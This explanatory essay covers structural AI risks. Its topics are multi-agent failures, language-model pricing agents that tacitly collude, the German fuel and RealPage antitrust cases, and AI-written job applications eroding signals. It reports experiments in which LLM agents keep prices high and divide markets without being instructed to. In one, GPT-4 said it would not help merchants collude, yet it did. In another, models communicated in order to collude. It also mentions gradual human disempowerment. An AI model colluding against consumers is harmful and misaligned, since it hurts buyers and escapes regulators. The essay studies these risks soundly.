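# Structural risks from interacting AI systems: how trust and institutional control could erode gradually, and why this is hard to prevent

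## What makes a risk structural

A structural risk is a risk of harm that comes from the way several people, organisations or AI systems interact, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The usual comparison from outside AI is climate change, in which billions of people burn fossil fuels for ordinary reasons and the planet warms even though their engines and boilers work as intended. Writers on AI adopted the term in 2019 because people usually divided AI's dangers into deliberate misuse and technical accidents, which left out harms of this kind.

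Some of these harms fall on institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations through which people coordinate, such as a market, a court or the peer review of scientific papers. People trust institutions for things they cannot check themselves, such as that rival sellers compete on price or that somebody competent read a study before a journal printed it. Institutional control is the ability of people, acting through institutions, to set aims, contest decisions and correct errors. Both trust and control can erode, meaning that they wear away gradually with no single event to mark the failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) sets out the most far-reaching version of this worry, that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

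### Misuse, accidents and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk to discussions of AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay on the legal and security site Lawfare. They began with the two categories that most analysts then used, misuse and accidents. Misuse means that somebody uses AI unethically, for instance to make a fake video of a politician. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so steer policy towards ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer, and it may be better to intervene earlier.

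Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the European railways of 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so a state that feared attack could not mobilise partially and wait. The railways ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they may have made the war more likely and larger. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence for it.

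They drew two questions from this. The first is whether AI could change political, social or economic conditions so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to make risky choices. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI-assisted analysis of surveillance data allowed one state to locate another's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, the second state would have reason to fear losing them in a crisis, and so to fire early, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. They leave open how plausible this scenario is. Their less dramatic examples include markets that move towards monopoly because AI gives large firms an advantage, and privacy that shrinks because AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable to sell.

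The other question is how existing incentives shape the decisions people make about AI. One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

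Two works extend this second line of inquiry. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI developers can drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure, because the drift happens through those same procedures. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the related point that risk management can become an end in itself, with staff carrying out checks that no longer reduce danger. Both works draw heavily on disasters in other industries, which are a good reason to look for the pattern in AI companies but don't establish how common it is there.

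Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by what an analyst imagines changing. The analyst might imagine changing a malicious person's motives or access in a case of misuse, or an engineer's patience, competence or caution in an accident. In both cases, the analyst identifies one agent whose better behaviour would have significantly reduced the risk. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may help more than asking what set off the slide.

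### Google DeepMind's definition

Six years later Dafoe co-wrote a safety plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which turned the perspective into a definition. The plan deals with severe harms from artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts the risks into four areas according to the kind of remedy each needs. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In mistakes, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment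 or one system's safety controls would have prevented.

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan. These risks form a much bigger category than the others, they write, and each one often needs its own remedy. AI developers are also badly placed to supply these remedies, which are often new norms or institutions that can redirect powerful forces in society. In their chapter on risk areas, they add that people may first have to settle what should count as a solution through political debate, and that a single technical fix for most of these problems is unlikely. They do expect some indirect benefit from their work, because better methods for training models towards a chosen target would give regulators more options. This boundary seems reasonable for a technical programme, but a developer could carry out the entire plan perfectly and still leave structural risks for others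 to handle.

The same chapter defines structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause extends over a long enough period that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. The condition about time separates them from mistakes, which come from a short run of outputs while the surrounding society stays roughly constant. The summary at the front of the plan mentions neither intent nor time. The difference affects how to classify the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as high-frequency trading programs reacted to events and to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies found these programs did not cause the crash, but that they are widely considered contributors because they exploited temporary imbalances in the market.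 The crash seems to be a harm from interaction, which fits the summary's wording. But 15 minutes is too short to fit the chapter's definition, unless the cause is traced back to when traders began to compete on speed, years earlier.

The condition about intent also does not fit all of the chapter's own examples. Nobody needs to intend for AI companions to distract people from human relationships, for people to be unsure which information to trust, or for AI systems to take over more and more political and economic responsibilities. But the chapter also lists misinformation and dictatorships that use AI surveillance to entrench themselves, and some people plainly do intend those. The summary's wording is safer because it allows for cases where some participants act in bad faith but the harm does not depend on any one of them.

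### The one-change test

The essay and the plan lead to the same test: a risk is structural if no change to a single person, system or safeguard would have prevented the harm.

Suppose a city has ten skin clinics and 1,000 patients who want an appointment. Each patient tells an AI assistant to get the earliest slot it can. Each assistant books a slot at all ten clinics and cancels nine of them the night before, so the clinics hold 10,000 bookings for 1,000 visits. Calendars look full for months, slots come free too late for anyone to use them, and the clinics start to demand deposits that poorer patients cannot pay. This case passes the test for a structural risk. Every assistant did what its user wanted, and if one patient books only one slot, the other 999 still hold 9,990 bookings and that patient probably waits longest.

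Suppose one clinic's scheduling system misreads a date format and cancels every Monday appointment for a month. Many patients suffer, perhaps more seriously than in the first case. But however many are harmed, the risk isn't structural, because one confirmation step in that one system would have prevented it.

The test requires that the harm arise from interaction, because a harm with two independent causes can also survive any single change. If two thieves who have never met plan to rob the same shop on the same night, stopping one of them won't prevent a robbery, but that doesn't make the robbery structural. The answer can also depend on who counts as one participant. If a single company supplied all 1,000 assistants, it could end the overbooking with one update. The case would then seem to fail the test, at least until patients moved to a rival product that still booked ten slots.

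Whether the Uber crash counts as structural depends on what "the harm" covers. As a single event it does not count, because it would not have happened if the engineers had left the brake on. But the pressure to trade safety for a good demonstration would have remained, and with it much of the chance of a similar crash at Uber or a competitor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about the level of risk, whereas Shah and colleagues write about preventing harms. For erosion, it is better to ask about the level of risk, because there is no single event to prevent.

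### Agents that interact

The assistants in the clinic example are AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or messages. (Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but say the boundary is not always clear.) Together the assistants form a multi-agent system, a set of agents whose results depend on one another's actions, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. The assistants never exchange messages, but they affect one another's results because they share the clinics' calendars.

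In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described systems of interacting AI agents as still relatively rare. They expected these systems to spread, partly because a company that has paid to train one model can run millions of copies of it, and partly because agents that act and adapt on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a person. They also argued that making each agent safe by itself would not make the group safe. Two agents may each serve their own users faithfully and still conflict because the users want different things.

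They sort failures by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

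- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which makes deception and failed bargains more likely.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or in their connections can dramatically change how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to keep using, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops and become unpredictable.
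- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss gains that all of them could have shared.
- Emergent agency: a group of harmless systems can have goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents offer new openings for attack, and new ways to attack.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the first failure, miscoordination, with an experiment. They took two language models that chose actions for vehicles and trained one on the US practice of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model had learned a workable rule. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem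 as models get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' objectives and so may get worse as agents become more capable.

Multi-agent risk and structural risk overlap but are not the same. The two driving models fail the one-change test because retraining either one would have solved the problem. On a road with thousands of such vehicles, half following each convention, retraining one vehicle would achieve almost nothing. Conflict over a shared resource is a clearer case. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which 15 language models managed a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues note that once one agent takes too much, others often take more too, which leaves a single restrained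 agent with little influence over the result.

People usually handle such problems through institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on everyone at once by setting rules and liabilities that all parties know about and at least grudgingly accept. The main obstacle there is that regulators lack resources and expertise. No such authority exists between countries. Because institutions are the usual remedy, structural harm to one deserves more attention than the immediate damage would suggest, since a weakened court or regulator is less able to correct the next structural harm.

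### Objections to the label

Not everyone finds the term useful. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, tried to make its meaning clearer, but in a later comment on the post her co-author doubted that this was worth the effort. When something goes wrong, the co-author wrote, the cause can be malicious intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could reserve "structural" for harms that come mostly from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. The co-author preferred the law's finer scale, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. That scale is good for judging one person's state of mind, but it is less useful in the clinic example, where the patients' states of mind are not the problem.

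Published work supports the complaint about vagueness, because papers that warn of "structural risk" can mean different things by it. Months after the Lawfare essay, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) used "structural risks" more broadly, for AI's impact on society and its institutions, including joblessness. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) described much the same idea as Zwetsloot and Dafoe, effects that nobody can trace to individual actions, but called them "systemic risks". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses "systemic". *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risk into structural causes, causes within AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026), the phrase means a danger characteristic of one type of institution, such as market failure where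 market thinking dominates.

The standard reply, also given in the forum post, is that "structural" names a perspective rather than an exclusive category. An analyst can ask of any risk, including an accident or a case of misuse, how far incentives contributed to it. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures, but not what share of AI risk is structural. Shah and colleagues likewise call their four areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

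This answers the charge of vagueness, but a perspective that applies to every risk cannot by itself show which risks need a collective remedy. Treating the one-change test as a matter of degree partly addresses this problem. The test then estimates how much of the expected harm would remain after the single most effective change. Nearly all of it would remain for the overbooked clinics, almost none for the cancelled Mondays, and probably a good deal for self-driving cars under commercial pressure. These are still judgements about what would have happened, but they allow "mostly" to refer to a share of the expected harm.

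A separate dispute concerns blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, holds that most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) is structural. In his view, calling a risk an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests a villain, when most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to the world for a large personal gain. Rohin Shah, later first author of the DeepMind plan, replied to Krueger's post that "structural" sounds even more forgiving, as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger granted that the wording could have this drawback, but he worried more that people would see more careful developers as the solution and overlook the incentives to be less careful. The two concerns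 are compatible. The Uber engineers can deserve blame for switching off the brake, even though a new team would have faced the same pressure to impress the chief executive.

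## Pricing algorithms and competition

In a competitive market, a seller who charges too much loses customers to a cheaper rival. Sellers can avoid this by agreeing to keep prices high, which competition law forbids, or through tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement. Pricing software may make tacit collusion easier, and may produce it when no seller intends it.

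### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each use a program that checks the other's price and adjusts its own. Each program keeps its price high while the rival's price is high. If the rival undercuts it, the program soon cuts its own price, and the rival loses the customers it had just won. Economists call this response punishment, though the program needs no concept of punishing anyone. If the response is quick enough, neither station gains by undercutting, and the high price lasts.

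Suppose each station earns 15 per period while both charge the high price, and 10 per period while both charge the competitive price. A station that undercuts earns 25 once, and after that both charge the competitive price for good. Let $\delta$ be the weight a station puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's, so that 0 means only the present counts and a number close to 1 means the next period counts almost as much. Keeping to the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

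$$\frac{15}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 25 + \frac{10\,\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $15 \geq 25 - 15\delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least 2/3. Undercutting earns an extra 10 now but loses 5 in every later period. When $\delta$ is 2/3, all the later periods together count as much as two present ones, so the total loss is worth 10, the same as the gain.

Faster repricing raises $\delta$ because it shortens the period. Suppose a station values a profit one year away at 60% of the same profit today. If the stations can change prices only once a year, $\delta$ is 0.6 and undercutting pays. If they reprice every month, $\delta$ is the twelfth root of 0.6, or about 0.96, and if they reprice every day it is above 0.99. Profits per period also shrink, but all in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 2/3. With daily repricing, a station that undercuts keeps its extra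 customers for a day instead of a year. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give this speed of detection and response as a reason to expect algorithms to make collusion easier.

The calculation shows that high prices can last once sellers reach them, but leaves open whether they will. If each station expects the other to charge the competitive price, it expects only to lose customers by raising its own. People in this position would probably want to talk to each other about raising prices. Economists have used simulated markets to test whether algorithms can reach high prices without talking.

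### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a method by which a program estimates through trial and error how much profit each possible action will eventually bring. Two sellers of similar products set their prices at the same moment, over and over. Each program kept a table with one row for every pair of prices that the sellers could have charged in the previous period, and one column for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 15 columns. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, the program updated a single cell:

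$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually came to rely on their tables. They had no prior knowledge of the market, no instruction to collude and no way to communicate.

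Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (what a monopolist would earn). With two sellers, profits ended up between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, profits were about 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Early experiments with human subjects often found tacit collusion between two sellers, but rarely among three and almost never among four or more. Some newer experiments have found more of it in larger groups than the early ones did.

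A program that had failed to learn might also charge too much, so high profits alone would not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and then both raised their prices to the earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting left the seller worse off overall in more than 95% of cases. The programs also priced close to the competitive level when they gave future profits little weight or had no record of past prices, as the theory of repeated games predicts. These results seem good evidence that the programs had learned to deter undercutting.

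In a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change per hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few shops would let a program experiment on live customers for even a small part of that time. Competitors can also easily exploit such programs. These obstacles gave people reason to doubt that algorithms would collude by themselves in practice.

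### Pricing agents built on language models

A language model does not need such long training, because it already has general knowledge of business and can follow a plain instruction. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this with GPT-4 in nearly the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, a model set one seller's price after reading up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that its competitor was a computer.

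Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the version that stressed profit, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. With the version that mentioned undercutting, the average price was 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. A merchant could easily write either version without expecting it to affect competition.

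Fish and colleagues then searched the models' notes for a cause of the high prices. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they rewound the simulation to an earlier period, replaced a model's notes with a sentence advising against price wars, and let it continue. Prices were then substantially higher, which shows that the notes influence them. But the models rarely mentioned price wars, so avoiding them may explain only part of the high prices in ordinary runs.

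The result held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell reduced competition in another way, by dividing the market among themselves.

Other results are less worrying. Fish and colleagues also had models bid against each other in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The models often bid well below the item's value when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments. When the instructions instead stressed that higher bids win more often, the models bid almost the full value and made hardly any profit.

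Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically what happens when the sellers differ in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "myopic" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
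|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
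| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices sharply, but differences in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed, which kept prices up, although they took longer to settle. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too, but three agents reached higher prices than two. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini and found the same broad pattern. They also found that explicitly instructing the agents to avoid collusion affected their behaviour.

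The two papers report different results from making models less patient. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price barely moved, and the models' notes mentioned price wars more often. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a short horizon removed the effect completely. This is probably because a model with a mild preference for earlier profit still plans for the future, which a short horizon makes pointless. Real firms' instructions are probably closer to the mild version, since few owners would tell their software to ignore future profit.

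It is also unclear how much real sellers' agents will differ from one another. Keppo and colleagues argue that firms use different models, instructions and data, and their results suggest this should make collusion much less common than experiments with identical agents indicate. But a few companies supply most of the leading models, and competing sellers could copy the same popular pricing instructions. Fish and colleagues also found prices above the competitive level even when the two sellers used different instructions. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say such uses are too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale. The best evidence from a real market therefore comes from older software.

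### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its cost. They had detailed price data because Germany requires stations to report their prices, but they had no list of which stations had bought the software.

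They inferred adoption from each station's behaviour, looking for a sudden, lasting change in four things: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this standard, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software. Some stations will be misclassified, since a new manager could also change several of these at once.

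Adopters might also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins. A station that expects its area to become busier may have more reason to buy the software, and would have earned more anyway. To address this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, because a brand's headquarters can encourage adoption, for instance by paying part of the cost, for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station. This method works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin solely through the software.

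Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, report that adoption raised margins by about 15% overall. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them adopted, by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about 3 cents. When only one of two rivals adopted, margins did not change. In a 2020 draft, Assad reported the same pattern but smaller increases of 9% overall and 28% where both of two stations adopted, so the exact sizes depend on the analysis.

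Assad and colleagues found higher margins only at stations that had competitors. This helps to answer the usual defence of pricing software, made by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, that it helps firms anticipate demand and get goods to the people who value them most. If better prediction explained the German result, stations without local competitors should have gained too. In areas where every station adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This fits the repeated game, where a quick response makes undercutting pointless.

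Nobody outside the industry knows which program each station used, so competing stations may have had separate programs that learned to match each other, or the same program from one vendor. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence that any of the firms behaved anticompetitively.

The study suggests that the one-change test of structural risk does not apply neatly to tacit collusion. In a town with two stations, removing the software from one would apparently bring margins back down, so a single change would prevent the harm there. But that station would presumably lose profit, and nearly all of the effect across thousands of stations would remain.

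### Why laws about agreements miss it

Competition law usually focuses on communication between sellers. Clark and Ershov explain that this is partly because it is hard to be certain that collusion caused high prices. Also, when people coordinate, the rule they follow exists only in their heads, whereas a meeting or a message leaves a trace. Two stations whose programs have learned to match each other leave no such trace. In most jurisdictions, a firm that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law, even if its customers pay what a cartel would have charged.

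Some economists have therefore suggested examining the pricing rule itself. A program's rule is in its code, so an authority could forbid rules that punish price cuts. It could also test the program in a simulated market before firms use it, to see how it responds when a rival undercuts it. Forbidding certain rules is harder with language models because no line of code contains the rule, and a small change in the instructions can change the price. Testing is still possible, but Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can look harmless against one competitor and keep prices high against another.

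Asking a model whether it would collude does not help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, they were told it would not. Several merchants could accept that answer, use the model in good faith and still end up with prices well above the competitive level. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, a senior US Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning may make firms more careful about the software they buy, but it does not turn tacit collusion into an agreement.

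Some AI agents that collude do at least leave messages that an investigator could read. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### RealPage and rivals that share a vendor

Courts have more evidence to consider when competitors share data through one vendor. The vendor may collect information from rival firms and use it to recommend a price to each of them, which lets the firms coordinate without contacting one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub. A court can examine the contracts and the flow of data, but it still has to decide whether they amount to an agreement.

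The main American test involved RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. According to the law firms Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), the renters claimed that the defendants had conspired to inflate rents and exchanged sensitive information about rents and leases. The settling defendants deny any wrongdoing.

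Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, cites a filing of 15 October 2026 and reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlement that ended the renters' case. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants also agreed to change their business practices, and the court did not decide who was right. The case therefore shows that sharing data through a vendor can be expensive for landlords, but it does not establish that the software raised rents or that using it was illegal.

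The federal government brought its own case, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the terms the department announced in November 2025, the software may no longer use competitors' current non-public data to recommend a rent, and RealPage may train its models on such data only once it is at least a year old. Local cases continued, and in September 2026 the District of Columbia agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords (Monterose, 2026, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

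Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the federal case. Restricting data seems a sensible remedy, but it may weaken competition if only some firms lose access. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied another petrol market, where one firm lost access to detailed data on competitors' prices after an antitrust settlement while the others kept theirs. Competition weakened and margins rose. Byrne and colleagues explain this as a form of commitment, presumably because a firm that cannot see its rivals' price cuts cannot quickly match them. A rule that takes the data away from every landlord at once avoids that imbalance, but a settlement with only some of the firms in a market may not.

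States have also begun to write their own rules. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several owners. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It forbids firms to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. Both laws target shared software. Two petrol stations with separate programs that react only to posted prices would fall outside New York's law, which covers housing, and probably outside California's too, because they share no algorithm and have made no agreement.

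## AI-written job applications and AI-assisted peer review

Employers read application letters because they cannot watch every applicant work, and journal editors ask other researchers for written reviews because they cannot check every study. These texts are useful partly because someone had to put effort into them. AI can now write them in seconds, and the people who judge them increasingly use AI too.

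### Why a tailored letter used to mean something

A costly signal is an act that gives others evidence of a quality because the act is easier for people who have that quality. Economists usually trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. Much of the later work is about education, where a hard degree can show ability even if the job doesn't require what the student learned.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 20 of them strong and 80 weak, and the employer will shortlist 20. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes a strong applicant 1 unit of effort, because someone who knows the work can quickly say something sensible about it. It takes a weak applicant 4 units. A place on the shortlist is worth 3 units of effort to either. If the employer shortlists applicants who send a tailored letter, a strong applicant gains 3 − 1 = 2 units by writing one, and a weak applicant would lose 1.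 Only the strong applicants write, so they fill the shortlist.

Now suppose AI reduces the effort of writing a tailored letter to 0.1 for everyone. All 100 applicants send one, because a one-in-five chance of a place is worth 0.6. The employer can no longer use the letters to tell strong applicants from weak ones, and if it shortlists 20 applicants at random, about 4 will be strong. A strong applicant's expected gain falls from 2 to 0.5, while a weak applicant's rises from 0 to 0.5.

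Letters stop distinguishing strong applicants from weak ones because AI reduces the effort a weak applicant needs to less than 3, the value of the place to them. If AI made letters easier to write but weak applicants still needed more than 3 units of effort, the signal would survive. The result also passes the one-change test for a structural risk, because a strong applicant who gives up AI spends 1 unit of effort on the same chance, worth 0.6, and the employer cannot tell that letter from the other 99.

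### Cover letters on a freelance platform

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, including, for most workers, the time between opening a job post and applying. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, roughly halfway through this period, and the platform added its own proposal-writing tool in April 2023.

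To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about the specific job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered things a worker could reuse in any proposal, such as relevant experience and clear English. The job-specific questions counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if the worker had copied almost all of it from an earlier proposal. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

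Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored proposals highly. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between proposals) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by about $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to tailor it more and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal on average, but this was still enough effort to distinguish stronger workers from weaker ones.

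In the last months of the data, from late March 2024, the average proposal scored 7.5 out of 18, up from 5.2 before ChatGPT. Proposals from the platform's own tool averaged 11.9. A one-standard-deviation increase in score was now worth only about $15 to employers, and a higher score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Employers also had more to read, because the average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29 before.

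Employers began to give less weight to how well applications were tailored soon after ChatGPT appeared, and much less once the platform's tool arrived. Removing the tool would therefore probably have helped, because one click is easier than pasting a job post into a chatbot. But removing it would not have restored the old market, since workers could still use the chatbot.

Because Galdin and Silbert could not directly observe how the change affected the quality of hires, they estimated workers' abilities from data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market with proposals that carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers in this market tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they lose out when employers can't recognise them and choose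 more by price.

Employers in the simulation lost almost nothing, because the lower wages roughly made up for the weaker work. Workers as a group lost about 4% of what they had gained from the market. The true effect by 2024 was probably smaller than the simulated one, because employers still gave tailoring some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of the same tool using a simpler measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between the cover letter and the job post. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. It fell for letters written with or without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own letters also lost some of the benefit of tailoring.

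In a result they call preliminary, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs during the five months after the launch. This doesn't show whether the people hired were less able, and Galdin and Silbert expect most of the harm to come from that. So there is good evidence that letters lost much of their value as a signal, at least on this platform, but the evidence of harm depends on a model. Both studies cover short jobs with dozens of applicants from around the world, and letters may matter less where an employer would interview several people anyway.

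### Who gains from AI writing help

The old signal could exclude capable people who wrote badly, perhaps because they were writing in a second language. Cui and colleagues found that the tool improved letters most for workers who had previously tailored them least. Access to the tool also raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, though this estimate did not hold up in all of their checks.

They also cite a trial by Wiles, Munyikwa and colleagues (2023) of an older kind of writing aid that did not generate text. The aid improved job seekers' results without making employers less satisfied, which suggests that poor writing had kept employers from recognizing some good workers. By contrast, they cite an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues (2026), who found that generative AI can make screening less accurate. The results may differ because a tool for correcting errors leaves the applicant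 to supply the content, whereas a generative tool can also make it look as though the applicant has read the job post.

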